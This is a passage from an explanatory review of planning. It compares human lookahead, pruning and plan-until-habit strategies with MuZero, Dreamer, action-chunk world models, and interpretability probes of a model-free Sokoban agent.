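| 5 to 20 seconds allowed per move | 30 | +0.6 | no clear change |

In the practice experiment, van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. People also moved faster in later sessions, so taking longer does not explain the deeper planning. In the time-pressure experiment, people searched more deeply when they had more time but also overlooked more patterns, which may explain why they played no better. It is not clear why extra time would make people less attentive.

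Practice in the laboratory did not improve the weights in people's value functions, perhaps because these players started with a good idea of which patterns mattered. The phone users started with worse weights, which improved with practice. The model describes the values people use at each stage of practice, but it does not explain how they learn them.

Psychologists have long debated whether experts see further ahead or just recognise more patterns (Gobet and Waters, 2023, *Searching for answers*). In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud and found no difference in search between stronger and weaker players, but the stronger ones remembered positions better. Later experiments found that time pressure, or having to count backwards, harmed experts' play more than novices', which suggests that experts rely more on search. In four-in-a-row, stronger players were better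 at reconstructing the patterns that the value function uses. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players who recognise these patterns faster can evaluate more positions in the same time, and so search more deeply.

### Stopping at a loss

People also save effort by abandoning a branch when they reach something bad. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (2012), Huys, Eshel and colleagues had 46 volunteers move between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two buttons. Each button in a given box always led to the same next box and the same gain or loss. Volunteers made two to eight moves per trial. One particular move earned 140 points, and a few others lost 70, 100 or 140, depending on the volunteer's group.

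A loss of 70 followed by a gain of 140 is worth 70 overall, but someone who stops thinking at the loss sees only −70. Huys and colleagues modelled this as a probability, p, of stopping after a large loss and counting everything beyond it as zero. On average, the sequence then appears to be worth:

−70 + (1 − p) × 140

This is 70 if the person never stops (p = 0), 0 if p = 0.5 and −42 if p = 0.8. Huys and colleagues fitted one stopping probability for large losses and another for all other moves. The probability for large losses was higher in 40 of the 46 people.

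An ordinary dislike of losses does not explain the result. People treated losses as about 1.4 times as important as equal gains, so a loss of 100 followed by a gain of 140 would be worth 0. For the two together to look as bad as the loss alone, the loss would have to count 2.4 times. Models that allowed for this dislike still fitted better when they included pruning.

People also kept pruning when it hurt their results. In the group with losses of 140, pruning did no harm because an equally good route always avoided those losses. In the group with losses of 70, pruning often made people miss the larger gain behind the loss, yet they were about as likely to prune. Huys and colleagues conclude that large losses trigger pruning as a reflex. People did not always prune, however. They would accept a loss of 70 at the start of a three-move problem, but they tended to avoid the same loss when the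 same three moves came at the end of a five-move problem.

In *Heuristic pruning of decision trees at low probabilities and probability discounting* (2025), people planning three-step journeys for a spaceship tended to ignore unlikely outcomes. Older adults planned less deeply than younger ones, but the experimenters found no age difference in the tendency to ignore unlikely outcomes.

### Planning until habit takes over

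Counting everything beyond the search as zero works badly when most of the reward comes at the end. The plan-until-habit scheme instead uses a learned value there. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, proposed that people plan in this way. The steps are:

1. The agent settles on a depth, k, that it has the time and memory to search.
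2. For each action, it uses its world model to predict the next k rewards.
3. At the last state it has predicted, sₖ, it looks up a value learned from past reward.
4. It adds these together, counting later amounts for less, and favours the action with the highest total.

The total is r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹ rₖ + γᵏ V(sₖ). This has the same form as the multi-step return used in TD learning, except that the agent predicts the rewards instead of waiting to receive them. The agent acts only on stored value when k = 0 and plans in full when k reaches the end of the problem.

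The stored value can decide the outcome. Suppose a person must choose between two branches, each with three rewards, and the discount factor is 0.9.

| Branch | First reward | Second reward | Third reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Right | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The person searches two steps ahead and uses stored values for the third. If those values are correct, the totals are:

Left = 0 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 10 = 9.9

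Right = 3 + 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 4 = 8.94

The person goes left. But suppose the reward at the end of the left branch used to be 5 and the stored value is out of date. The left branch then seems worth 1.8 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.85, so the person goes right, even though they predicted the first two steps perfectly. Any stored value below about 8.8 would have the same effect. If the person knows about the new reward and looks one step further, they will find the reward of 10 and choose correctly.

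To test whether people plan this way, Keramati and colleagues extended the two-step task to three stages. Each choice usually led to one state and occasionally to another, and only one of the four final states held a reward at any time. After a win, the three strategies predict different first choices on the next trial:

| Transitions before the win | Full planning (k = 2) | Planning until habit (k = 1) | Habit (k = 0) |
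|---|---|---|---|
| Common, common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

The full planner aims for the final state that held the reward, while the planner with a depth of one aims for the middle state it passed through, because the win raised that state's stored value.

Fifteen people had two seconds for each choice and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, a mixture of full planning and planning until habit best explained the first choice, and adding pure habit was unnecessary. The group with less time relied more on planning until habit. The groups were small, but the result supports the idea that people under time pressure shorten their search and rely more on stored values.

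It also shows that people do not always treat the rest of a branch as worthless. All the reward came at the final stage, so someone who looked one step ahead and valued everything beyond that at zero would have had no reason to prefer either first choice. Huys and colleagues had tested whether learned values stood in for the branches people cut in their own task, and found that adding these values did not improve the model's fit. The results may differ because their task gave a gain or loss on every move, so people could compare options even after cutting the search short.

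The four-in-a-row model also searches a few moves ahead and then relies on an estimated value for the position it reaches. It computes this value from patterns, so it can score positions the player has never seen, which is impossible with values stored separately for each state. The experiments suggest that human plans usually combine search with learned value, so an error in either can spoil the plan.

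### Deciding when to think further

Resource-rational accounts assume that people make the best use they can of limited time and mental capacity, so searching any branch further is worthwhile only if it might change the choice. In the example above, the right branch is worth 8.94 and the left branch appears to be worth 5.85. Another step of search could be worth the effort if the stored value of 5 might really be 10, but not if the person is sure that 5 is roughly right.

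*Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* (2019) applies this principle to planning until habit. Its model extends the branches where further search is most likely to help and uses stored values for the rest, so the depth of search can differ from branch to branch.

Chess players seem to allocate their time in a similar way. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an analysis of 12.5 million online games that used a chess program to estimate how much a deep search would improve on a shallow one in each position. Players spent longer on positions where the improvement was greater, and stronger players showed this pattern more clearly. The pruning results are harder to explain this way, because people pruned just as readily when doing so lost them points. Ignoring what comes after a large loss might still be a good rule in everyday life, even though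 it was a bad one in that experiment.

### Simulation in the brain

Some of the most direct evidence of lookahead comes from rats. Cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, each fire when a rat is in a particular place. When a rat pauses at a fork in a maze, cells for places further along each path fire in order, as though the rat were running ahead. These sequences often match the route it then takes.

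Brain recordings from people also show rapid sequences, with 40 to 200 milliseconds between steps, which researchers have linked to planning. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a slower process, at about 800 milliseconds per state, which may be closer to the conscious experience of thinking ahead. At that speed, the people who had 0.7 seconds to respond in the three-stage task could not have completed a single step, so they must have used a faster process or done some of the planning beforehand, for example when they saw the previous reward. Researchers do not yet know whether the fast and slow sequences serve different functions.

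People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, in the lower middle part of the front of the brain, often struggle to plan errands and other everyday activities. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* compared ten such patients with eight who had brain damage elsewhere and 30 healthy people of similar age. Each played 40 games of four-in-a-row against a computer. The median rating was −66 for the ventromedial patients, 33.5 for the other patients and 27.5 for the healthy group.

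They overlooked more patterns than either comparison group. They also searched less deeply than the other patients, but the difference from the healthy group alone was not significant (p = 0.073), so the evidence is stronger for more oversights than for shallower search. The weights in their value functions were not significantly worse, but with only ten patients the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference.

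Nearly all of these patients had earlier done a version of the two-step task, along with further patients and a separate healthy group. None of the three groups showed significant model-based planning in their choices, but all three slowed down after a rare transition, which suggests they had learned which outcomes to expect. Most participants were middle-aged or older, an age at which people tend to plan less on this task, and planning may have earned them too little to be worth the effort. Since people of similar age showed clear signs of planning in four-in-a-row, a low score on the two-step task is poor evidence that someone cannot plan.

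### Plans that last for months

A game of four-in-a-row lasts a few minutes, and a search six moves deep covers much of what matters. A plan to change careers may take half a year. With one choice between two options each day, there would be 2¹⁸⁰ possible sequences, or about 10⁵⁴. Pruning and good value estimates make the search easier, but a person who looked only six days ahead would have to rely on those estimates for nearly all of the plan.

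Hierarchical planning can avoid this problem. A person choosing between two options at each point can first plan six months (64 sequences), then the four weeks of the first month (16) and the seven days of the first week (128). They compare only 208 sequences in total and can leave the later details until they reach those months and weeks. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* (2014) describes simulated agents that tend to lose their place in a long plan. Jumping from one subgoal to the next can let such an agent reach a goal that it would otherwise miss. An agent may also be able to predict the result of a whole stage even if it can't predict each step, just as someone can judge their chances of winning a chess game without foreseeing the moves.

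The savings depend on a good choice of subtasks. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues explain in *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025) that a model of longer stretches of behaviour covers the same period in fewer predictions, so fewer errors build up. But a poor division into subtasks can slow learning or rule out the best plan. For example, a robot with a fixed routine for opening doors may fail to open one that sticks and needs a push and a jiggle. How an agent can find good subtasks for itself is still an open problem.

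People divide problems into parts. Huys, Lally and colleagues (2015), in *Interplay of approximate planning strategies*, found that people in a version of the six-box task came to favour particular sequences of moves for reaching subgoals, and that these sequences differed from person to person. Daniel, Schuck and Niv (2015), in *How to divide and conquer the world one step at a time*, describe three strategies in those results: pruning, breaking a long sequence into shorter ones, and reusing earlier solutions. People also use the layout of a space when they choose a route. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* (2026) cites a maze experiment in which people choosing between two equally long paths preferred the one that crossed fewer boundaries between clusters of locations.

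A person can then plan the broad outline and carry out the immediate steps within each part by habit. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* (2020) suggests that a planner could store the solution to a common subtask, such as getting from the bed to the bedroom door, and reuse it in larger plans. Planning until habit works the other way around, with the person planning the near future and relying on learned values for what lies beyond it.

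In these experiments, people can finish each subtask within seconds or minutes and try it many times. Someone planning a career has to choose subgoals with little feedback, and may have to judge the value of a job they have never done. Because they have no past reward from that job, they must generalise its value from other experiences or from what people have told them. If their estimate is wrong, they may not find out for months. It is also unclear how finishing an application form comes to seem worth an evening's work when the form itself brings no reward.

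## MuZero and Dreamer, which learn a world model

AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and Go, as a person starts a game of four-in-a-row knowing its rules. MuZero, from the AI company DeepMind, instead learns from experience what its actions lead to, then searches through its predictions. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) reported in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* that MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without being given the rules, and set new records on a collection of 57 Atari video games.

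Newer systems have surpassed MuZero, but researchers have studied it in detail, so it offers unusually good evidence of what a learned model contributes. Dreamer, a family of agents from the same period, also learns a model but uses it only for training, not to look ahead when it acts.

### One decision by MuZero

MuZero learns three functions. The representation function, h, turns recent observations into a hidden state, a long list of numbers. In Go the observations are the last eight board positions, and in Atari they are the last 32 screens and the actions that went with them. The dynamics function, g, takes a hidden state and an action and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function, f, takes a hidden state and predicts a value and a policy. During the search, this policy is called the prior because it gives each action a probability before any lookahead.

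MuZero's search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006. Until then, Plaat explains, programmers made their programs try every move, in case a harmless-looking one hid a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search samples moves and skips some by design, and it worked much better in Go. Early versions evaluated a position by playing random moves from it, but MuZero uses a learned value instead.

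To choose an action, MuZero encodes the current observation as the root of a tree and runs a fixed number of simulations, 800 per move in board games and 50 in Atari. Each simulation starts at the root and repeatedly takes the action with the highest score:

score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the average return from earlier simulations that took action a in state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. P(s, a) is the prior probability of the action, N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have taken it, and N(s) is the total for all actions in that state. The multiplier c is 1.25 + log[(N(s) + 19,653) / 19,652], which rises only from 1.25 to 1.29 over 800 simulations. The Q term favours actions that have led to high returns, while the other term favours actions that have a high prior probability and that the search has rarely tried.

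Suppose that after ten simulations the root has these entries:

| Action | Prior | Simulations | Average return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 8 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| B | 0.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.03 |

Action A has done better on average, but the next simulation takes action B because two simulations are not much evidence. The simulation continues down the tree until it reaches an untried action. MuZero then calls g once to predict the reward and the new hidden state, and f once to get that state's value and prior. Each simulation therefore adds one state to the tree.

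MuZero then passes the result back up the path. It calculates a return for each action by adding the predicted rewards that followed to the value of the new state, counting later amounts for less. If the return for B is 0.2, B's average falls to (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2) / 3 = 0.4 and its score to 0.81. A's score has risen slightly to 0.88, so the search goes back to A. A return of 0.8 would have raised B's average to 0.6, and the search would have stayed with B.

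After the last simulation, MuZero picks an action at random, with more-visited actions more likely to be chosen. It acts, receives a new observation and searches again.

In each simulation, MuZero predicts a limited number of rewards and uses a learned value to estimate the rest, as in the plan-until-habit account of human choice. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 9×9 Go, the average depth of the search tree is about 15 moves with 400 simulations and about 30 with more than 10,000, so doubling the depth takes some 25 times as much search. In the Atari game Pong, 50 simulations also reach about 15 steps. If each action lasts four frames, as in the original tests of MuZero, those 15 steps cover one second of a game that can last half an hour.

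### What MuZero trains on

MuZero stores its games in a replay buffer. To train, it picks a moment from a stored game, encodes the observation, and feeds its model the actions that it really took over the next five steps. At each step it compares three predictions with what it now knows:

| Prediction | Target |
|---|---|
| Reward | The reward that MuZero received |
| Value | In board games, the final result; in Atari, the rewards of the next n steps plus the search's value estimate at the end of them |
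| Policy | The share of simulations that the search gave to each action |

Training adds up the errors in all three over the present moment and the five predicted steps, then adjusts the three functions together to reduce the total.

The policy target trains the prior to match the result of the search. Each search uses hundreds of simulations to correct the prior, so after training, the next search starts from a better prior. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, treats this feedback loop between search and training as one of MuZero's main lessons.

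Nothing in the table requires the hidden state to resemble the board or the screen. The model can ignore background clouds in a game if they don't affect the score. Researchers call a model value-equivalent if the returns it predicts match the real ones, whatever else it leaves out. MuZero's model does not contain the rule that a game ends when someone wins. The search can continue past the end of the game, and training teaches the model to keep predicting the same result there.

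On Atari, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best model-free agent of the time, which had used nearly twice as much experience. Schrittwieser and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on Ms. Pac-Man, training the same network with Q-learning and no search. This version learned more slowly than MuZero and ended with a much lower score. The result is stronger evidence for search than the comparison with R2D2 because the network size and amount of training were the same, although it comes from a single game.

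### Search during training and at the moment of choice

If a program searches before every move, both during and after training, its strength could come from search at either stage. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated the two effects in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained versions of MuZero on eight tasks, including 9×9 Go, Sokoban, two Atari games and three tasks in which a simulated body had to run, stand or swing upright. In the table, 0% is the score of a random policy and 100% is the score of the full program.

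| Where the agent uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| For both of these | 90.3% |
| For both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100% |

The agent in the first row still looked one step ahead when it computed its training targets, so it was not fully model-free. Most of the benefit of deeper search came during training. An agent trained with search could stop searching and still keep about 90% of its score, because its policy had learned from the search results. The exceptions were Go and swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, where searching when choosing actions made a large difference.

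The agents also learned reasonable policies when the search during training went only two steps deep, even in Go and Sokoban. Schrittwieser and colleagues had seen a similar contrast between Atari and Go. In Atari, the trained policy played well with no lookahead, and extra search stopped helping at about 100 simulations. In Go, MuZero kept improving with more search time, up to ten seconds per move, a hundred times longer than in training.

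Hamrick and colleagues suspect that many popular test environments require little reasoning. If so, the results in the table reflect the choice of tasks as much as the value of planning. In all eight tasks, the agents were also tested on what they had practised. Planning should matter more in a new situation, where a policy learned earlier no longer fits.

To check this, the experimenters trained agents on up to 100 mazes in a simplified Pac-Man game and tested them on mazes they had never seen. Search with the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations and then made play much worse. When the experimenters replaced the learned model with the game itself, so that every prediction was correct, search helped more, but the scores levelled off far below those of an agent trained on the new mazes. The planner in the corridor could recalculate everything from its model, but MuZero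 cannot search a whole maze, so it relies on a value function and a prior that it learned in the training mazes.

A value function can badly damage planning even when the model is perfect. In a further test, Hamrick and colleagues let trained agents plan with the true game, but had them try all actions evenly, without the prior to guide them. Scores fell sharply, and in Sokoban the agents did far worse than if they had followed their policy without planning. The value function had learned from the states that the agents normally reached, and it misjudged the unusual states that this search reached.

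### What the learned model predicts well

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compared the rewards predicted by MuZero's model with the actual rewards in three environments: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. The predictions were almost perfect for the first few steps, but the errors grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested, which was ten steps in the first two environments and five in Breakout.

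The model was also less accurate for unfamiliar behaviour. He and colleagues listed every possible sequence of four or eight actions from a given state, ranked the sequences by how likely MuZero was to choose them, and found that predictions were less accurate for less likely sequences. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, a model saved early in training inaccurately evaluated the better policies that the agent learned later. These errors limit what planning can discover, because a search will not settle on a better plan unless the model rates it as better.

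The prior protects the search from these mistakes because it favours actions that MuZero has often taken, for which the model has had the most data. When He and colleagues removed the prior and judged positions by predicted rewards alone, planning with the learned model failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. MuZero's planning therefore depends on something close to habit. This also limits the search, which can improve on the current policy only a little at a time if it stays near it. He and colleagues speculate that the model may contribute less as a planner than as a richer way of computing values and policies.

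Guei and colleagues studied the same errors by training a decoder to turn MuZero's hidden states back into pictures. In Go and in Gomoku, a game of five in a row, the predicted boards were still accurate a few moves ahead but blurry by twenty. The Atari pictures were worse from the start. The ball in Breakout and the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man blurred or vanished, and quality dropped sharply beyond five steps, the length of the sequences used in training.

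A program with such a model can still play better than people, partly because the search averages many values. In Go, some of these values were too high and others too low, so the average was more accurate than a typical single estimate. Averaging made no difference in Pong, but the errors there stayed within a narrow range, and an error that raises the value of every option equally does not change which one is best. This tolerance for error has limits, since play in Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man got worse once the search ran to thousands of simulations, although larger trees improved play in Go and Gomoku.

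### Dreamer trains in imagination

Dreamer is a background planner like Dyna, except that it computes its policy from imagined experience only, as He and colleagues note. Danijar Hafner and colleagues published the third version, DreamerV3, in *Nature*, in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. It repeats the following steps:

1. The actor plays in the real environment, and the agent stores what happens.
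2. The world model trains on the stored sequences. It learns to predict rewards, whether the episode will continue, and hidden states from which it can reconstruct what the agent saw.
3. Starting from stored situations, the actor plays on inside the model for 15 steps.
4. The critic learns to estimate the return from each imagined state, using its own estimate for everything after the fifteenth step.
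5. The actor learns to prefer actions that lead to higher returns, according to the imagined rewards and the critic.

When Dreamer acts, it encodes the situation and takes an action from the actor without making any predictions, whereas MuZero may make 800 before a single move. Dreamer therefore needs less computation to choose an action, but like Dyna, it is slow to adapt when the world changes.

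The two designs also differ in what the model has to represent. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, distinguishes models that predict observations from those that predict a compact hidden state. Dreamer predicts hidden states but trains them to reproduce the image. Schrittwieser et al. object that reconstruction uses most of a model's capacity on detail that may not matter. But rewards can be rare, while images arrive at every step, so a model that has to account for the images has much more to learn from. He et al. suggest that such a model may generalise better when data are scarce, though they did not test this.

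### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft, a game in which players dig and build in a world of blocks, has become a standard test of long tasks. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to dig stone for a better one, find and smelt iron for a third, and then dig deep underground, all in a world that is different every time.

DreamerV3 was the first agent to find diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a curriculum of easier tasks. Each run had 100 million steps of play, about 58 days at the game's normal speed, and every run found at least one diamond. The other agents that Hafner and colleagues trained on the same task got as far as the iron pickaxe but never found a diamond.

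A Minecraft episode could last 36,000 steps, but DreamerV3 imagined only 15 at a time. Its critic estimated the rewards beyond those 15 steps, but discounting limited how much distant rewards could affect the estimate. With DreamerV3's discount factor of 0.997, a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of its full value, and one 5,000 steps away for less than a millionth. At the start of an episode, the reward for the diamond therefore adds almost nothing to the critic's estimate.

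The reward scheme made up for this by giving the agent a point the first time in each episode that it obtained each of twelve items on the way to the diamond, such as a log, a plank or a furnace. Each stage of the plan therefore led to a reward fairly soon. If only the diamond had earned a point, the same agent would have had almost no reason to chop down a tree, however good its world model was.

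*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), by Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap, describes Dreamer 4, which trained without playing Minecraft itself. It learned its world model from about 2,500 hours of recorded human play, then trained its policy inside that model. It used the ordinary mouse and keyboard controls, whereas DreamerV3 used simplified ones. Reaching a diamond with the ordinary controls takes more than 20,000 actions.

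Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get diamonds from recorded data alone, but it rarely succeeded. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of its hour-long test episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%, so even when it had the pickaxe it failed about 39 times out of 40. DreamerV3's perfect record is not comparable, because it counts training runs that produced at least one diamond in thousands of episodes. Both results show that training on short imagined sequences can produce behaviour that runs for thousands of steps, but not that it can do so reliably.

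### Why long predictions go wrong

Model-based agents keep their predictions short because each one starts from the last. If a model is right 99% of the time at each step, and one mistake spoils everything after it, the chance that a whole sequence is right shrinks quickly:

| Accuracy per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

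To predict ten times as far with the same reliability, a model has to make about a tenth as many mistakes.

Real errors are less regular than this. A predicted ball may be slightly out of place without ruining the plan, and Guei and colleagues found that some errors in Atari level off after about 100 steps. Other errors compound, because a small mistake can put the prediction in a situation the model wasn't trained on, where its next step is likely to be worse.

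An agent with a learned value can stop predicting early. Suppose a route of 100 steps ends in a reward of 10, there is no discounting, and any mistake in the prediction makes the route look worthless. If the agent has a 99% chance of predicting each step correctly and predicts all 100, it will value the route at 3.7 on average. If it predicts ten steps and then uses the correct value of 10, the average is 9.0. With a learned value of 7 instead, the average is 6.3, which is still more accurate than predicting every step. With a learned value of 3, the average is 2.7, which is less accurate than predicting every step.

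The critic adds its own error because it learns partly from its own estimates for later steps, so a mistake in one estimate spreads to earlier ones. In a 3,000-step task, using 100-step sequences shortens this chain from 3,000 estimates to about 30. Longer sequences therefore reduce the critic's error but increase the model's.

### Predicting ten actions at once

Park, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, tried to avoid this conflict. Their model takes a chunk of ten actions and predicts only the situation after the last one, so an imagined sequence of 100 steps needs only ten predictions. Klissarov and colleagues give the same reason for planning with longer stretches of behaviour.

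A chunk model, which predicts several steps at once, has a harder task than a one-step model. A one-step model that is right 99% of the time gets ten steps right about 90% of the time, so a ten-step chunk model has to beat 90% to be more accurate. On a robot puzzle, the one-step model's errors grew out of control over 100 steps, while the chunk models' errors grew much more slowly. But the robot performed worse when the chunks were too long, mainly because it is hard to predict so many actions ahead without seeing what happens along the way.

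The agent learned only from recorded data. Its actor learned to imitate chunks of action in the data and, in the tests, proposed 32 chunks at a time. Its critic, which learned from imagined sequences, picked the best one. Because the proposals resembled recorded behaviour, the model rarely had to predict the results of unfamiliar actions. MuZero's prior has the same effect.

The main tests used simulated robots and data sets of up to 100 million steps. The table shows how often each kind of agent succeeded. The three longer tasks are the larger maze, the eight cubes and the larger puzzle, where the hardest goals take between 700 and 3,000 steps.

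| Task | Best earlier model-based agent | Action-chunk agent | Best model-free agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move two cubes | 37% | 100% | 95% |
| Move eight cubes | 0% | 30% | 19% |
| Small button puzzle | 19% | 100% | 100% |
| Larger button puzzle | 1% | 99% | 91% |
| Walk through a medium maze | 27% | 36% | 98% |
| Walk through a giant maze | 0% | 0% | 82% |

The earlier model-based agents made essentially no progress on the longer tasks. The new agent led on four of the six, including a tie with a model-free agent on the small puzzle. With a one-step model instead of chunks, it could not move the eight cubes at all. It also failed almost completely in a separate set of tests when Park and colleagues replaced the part that proposed actions with a simpler one that could not represent several different ways of doing a task.

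In the mazes, which a humanoid robot has to walk through, the model-free agents stayed far ahead. Park and colleagues attribute this to the physics of walking. When a foot touches the ground, the forces change abruptly, so a tiny error in its predicted position can turn a step into a fall. They expect better models to narrow the gap. For now, the giant maze is a clear case of a long task in which learning a model did not help.

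### Where a long horizon comes from

A world model does not by itself give an agent a long horizon. One of the agents that failed on the longer tasks had, like the new agent, a model that predicted whole chunks of action, but it used the model to plan at the moment of choice. Its value function estimated how well the behaviour in the recordings would turn out, and it did not learn the value of any better behaviour. It scored 0% on all three tasks. The two agents differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the cause, but Park and colleagues also conclude that this kind of planning cannot replace learning values over the whole length of a task.

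As models improve, agents should be able to predict further before they have to rely on their critics. They will still need a critic to estimate rewards beyond the last prediction, and discounting will still limit how much distant rewards count. An agent with an excellent model, a poor critic and a single reward at the end of the task should still behave short-sightedly. Dreamer relied on a critic and a series of intermediate rewards to collect diamonds in Minecraft, and MuZero's strength in Atari depended on a policy and value estimates that accounted for rewards far beyond its one second of lookahead.

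Conversely, the model-free agent that did best in the giant maze learned from multi-step returns and crossed the maze without an explicit model of where its steps would take it. It may still have learned something about how the maze and its own body worked. Zhu points out that a policy often has to capture some of the workings of its environment to choose well, even if nobody trained it to predict anything. It is hard to tell from success rate alone whether such a policy can also plan, because a habit can look like planning here, as it can in the two-step task.

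## A Sokoban player that plans without an explicit model

Researchers can test whether an artificial agent plans by reading and changing the numbers in its network. They have done this in unusual detail for an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse. The agent learned only by model-free methods, without a built-in world model or search procedure.

### Why Sokoban calls for planning

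In the usual research version of Sokoban, the player moves around a walled 8-by-8 grid and must get four boxes onto four targets. Stepping into a box pushes it one square in the same direction. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a box against the outer wall can only slide along it. If a box gets stuck where it can't reach a target, the level is lost, even though the player can keep moving until time runs out. The order in which the player places the boxes also matters, because the first box on a target may block the way for the others.

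The agent earns 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and a small amount for every step. A short-sighted agent will therefore push the nearest box to the nearest target for a quick point, which can prevent it from earning the 10 points.

### An agent trained without a model

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza et al., 2019) introduced the agent. Its network, called a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM), has a memory laid out like the board, with a list of numbers for each square. At every step, the network receives the board and updates this memory several times before the agent acts. In the version that later researchers studied most, it makes three passes, or ticks, through three layers. The network then outputs a policy and a value, and keeps the memory for the next step.

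The training is ordinary actor-critic learning, and nothing in it asks the network to predict the next board.

After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of levels it had not seen before. An agent with a learned model and a fixed way of using it solved 84%, and one whose network imitates a planning algorithm solved 56%.

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, expecting a planner to cope with new situations, learn from fairly little data and do better with more time to compute. The DRC agent met all three expectations to some degree. When it trained on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, its success rate was only 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on familiar ones. With seven boxes instead of four, its performance fell by only 3.5%. Making it stand still for a few steps at the start of medium-difficulty levels raised its success rate by about 5%.

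The most informative of these results is that the agent benefits from standing still. The board does not change while the agent waits, so a fixed mapping from boards to moves would gain nothing. The network must be using the time to compute something, though it could be applying complicated rules of thumb rather than planning.

The agent also learned quickly compared with agents that have explicit models. In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger compared several agents after 50 million steps. The DRC agent solved 93% of levels, while the other existing agents, including MuZero and DreamerV3, each solved at most 45%. Their own agent, Thinker, solved 95%. Before each real move, it makes 19 imagined moves in a learned world model, and it learns from reward which imagined moves to try. They based this design on a neuroscience hypothesis that the brain plans with the same machinery it uses to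 act, but applies the actions to an internal model.

This comparison is weaker evidence about models than it seems. Chung and colleagues also trained an agent with the same model-free algorithm but a different network, and it solved only 57%. They suspect that the DRC agent does well because its network suits the game. A memory laid out like the board, in which each square exchanges information with its neighbours, lends itself to working out a route.

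### Reading planned moves from the network

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a DRC agent they had trained for 250 million steps. They define planning as forming possible sequences of actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and using them to guide behavior. They tested for this in three stages.

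The experimenters first tested whether the network represents its future moves. They labeled each square with the direction (up, down, left or right) in which the agent would next push a box off it, or with "never" if it would not. Suppose the agent is about to push a box three squares to the right, onto a target. The square where the box now stands and the next two squares are labeled "right", and the target is labeled "never". A second set of labels recorded the direction from which the agent itself would next step onto each square.

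They then trained linear probes to predict these answers. A probe takes the 32 numbers that one layer holds for a square, computes a weighted sum for each of the five answers and picks the answer with the highest sum. With only 160 weights, it can hardly work out a route. The probes did far better than similar ones that read the board directly, so the network must have done most of the computation. Adding the numbers for neighbouring squares made little difference, which suggests that the network stores its plan for each square at the matching place in its memory.

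Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and tested similar probes on the hardest levels. They report F1 scores, which penalise both missed moves and false alarms. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because a probe that always predicted "never" would be right about most squares. Their probe scored 86.4 out of 100 for box pushes and 72.3 for the agent's own steps. It could predict box pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Half of the ordinary training levels take no more than 30 steps to solve, so a 50-step plan can cover a whole level.

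### How a plan forms

In the second stage, Bush and colleagues used the probes to watch plans develop from tick to tick. Often several routes grew at once, some forward from a box and others backward from a target. This looks much like bidirectional search, in which two searches start from opposite ends and meet in the middle. Bidirectional search can greatly reduce the number of sequences to check. With three options at each step and a goal ten steps away, a search from one end checks up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, while two five-step searches check up to 2 × 3⁵ = 486 in total.

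The network also revised its plans. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This was the shortest route, but the box would have sealed the corridor, and the agent could not have got behind it for the next push or reached another box beyond it. Within a few ticks, the network changed its plan to a longer route that worked. In other levels, it changed which box it would push to which target, or found a new route after the experimenters added a wall partway through.

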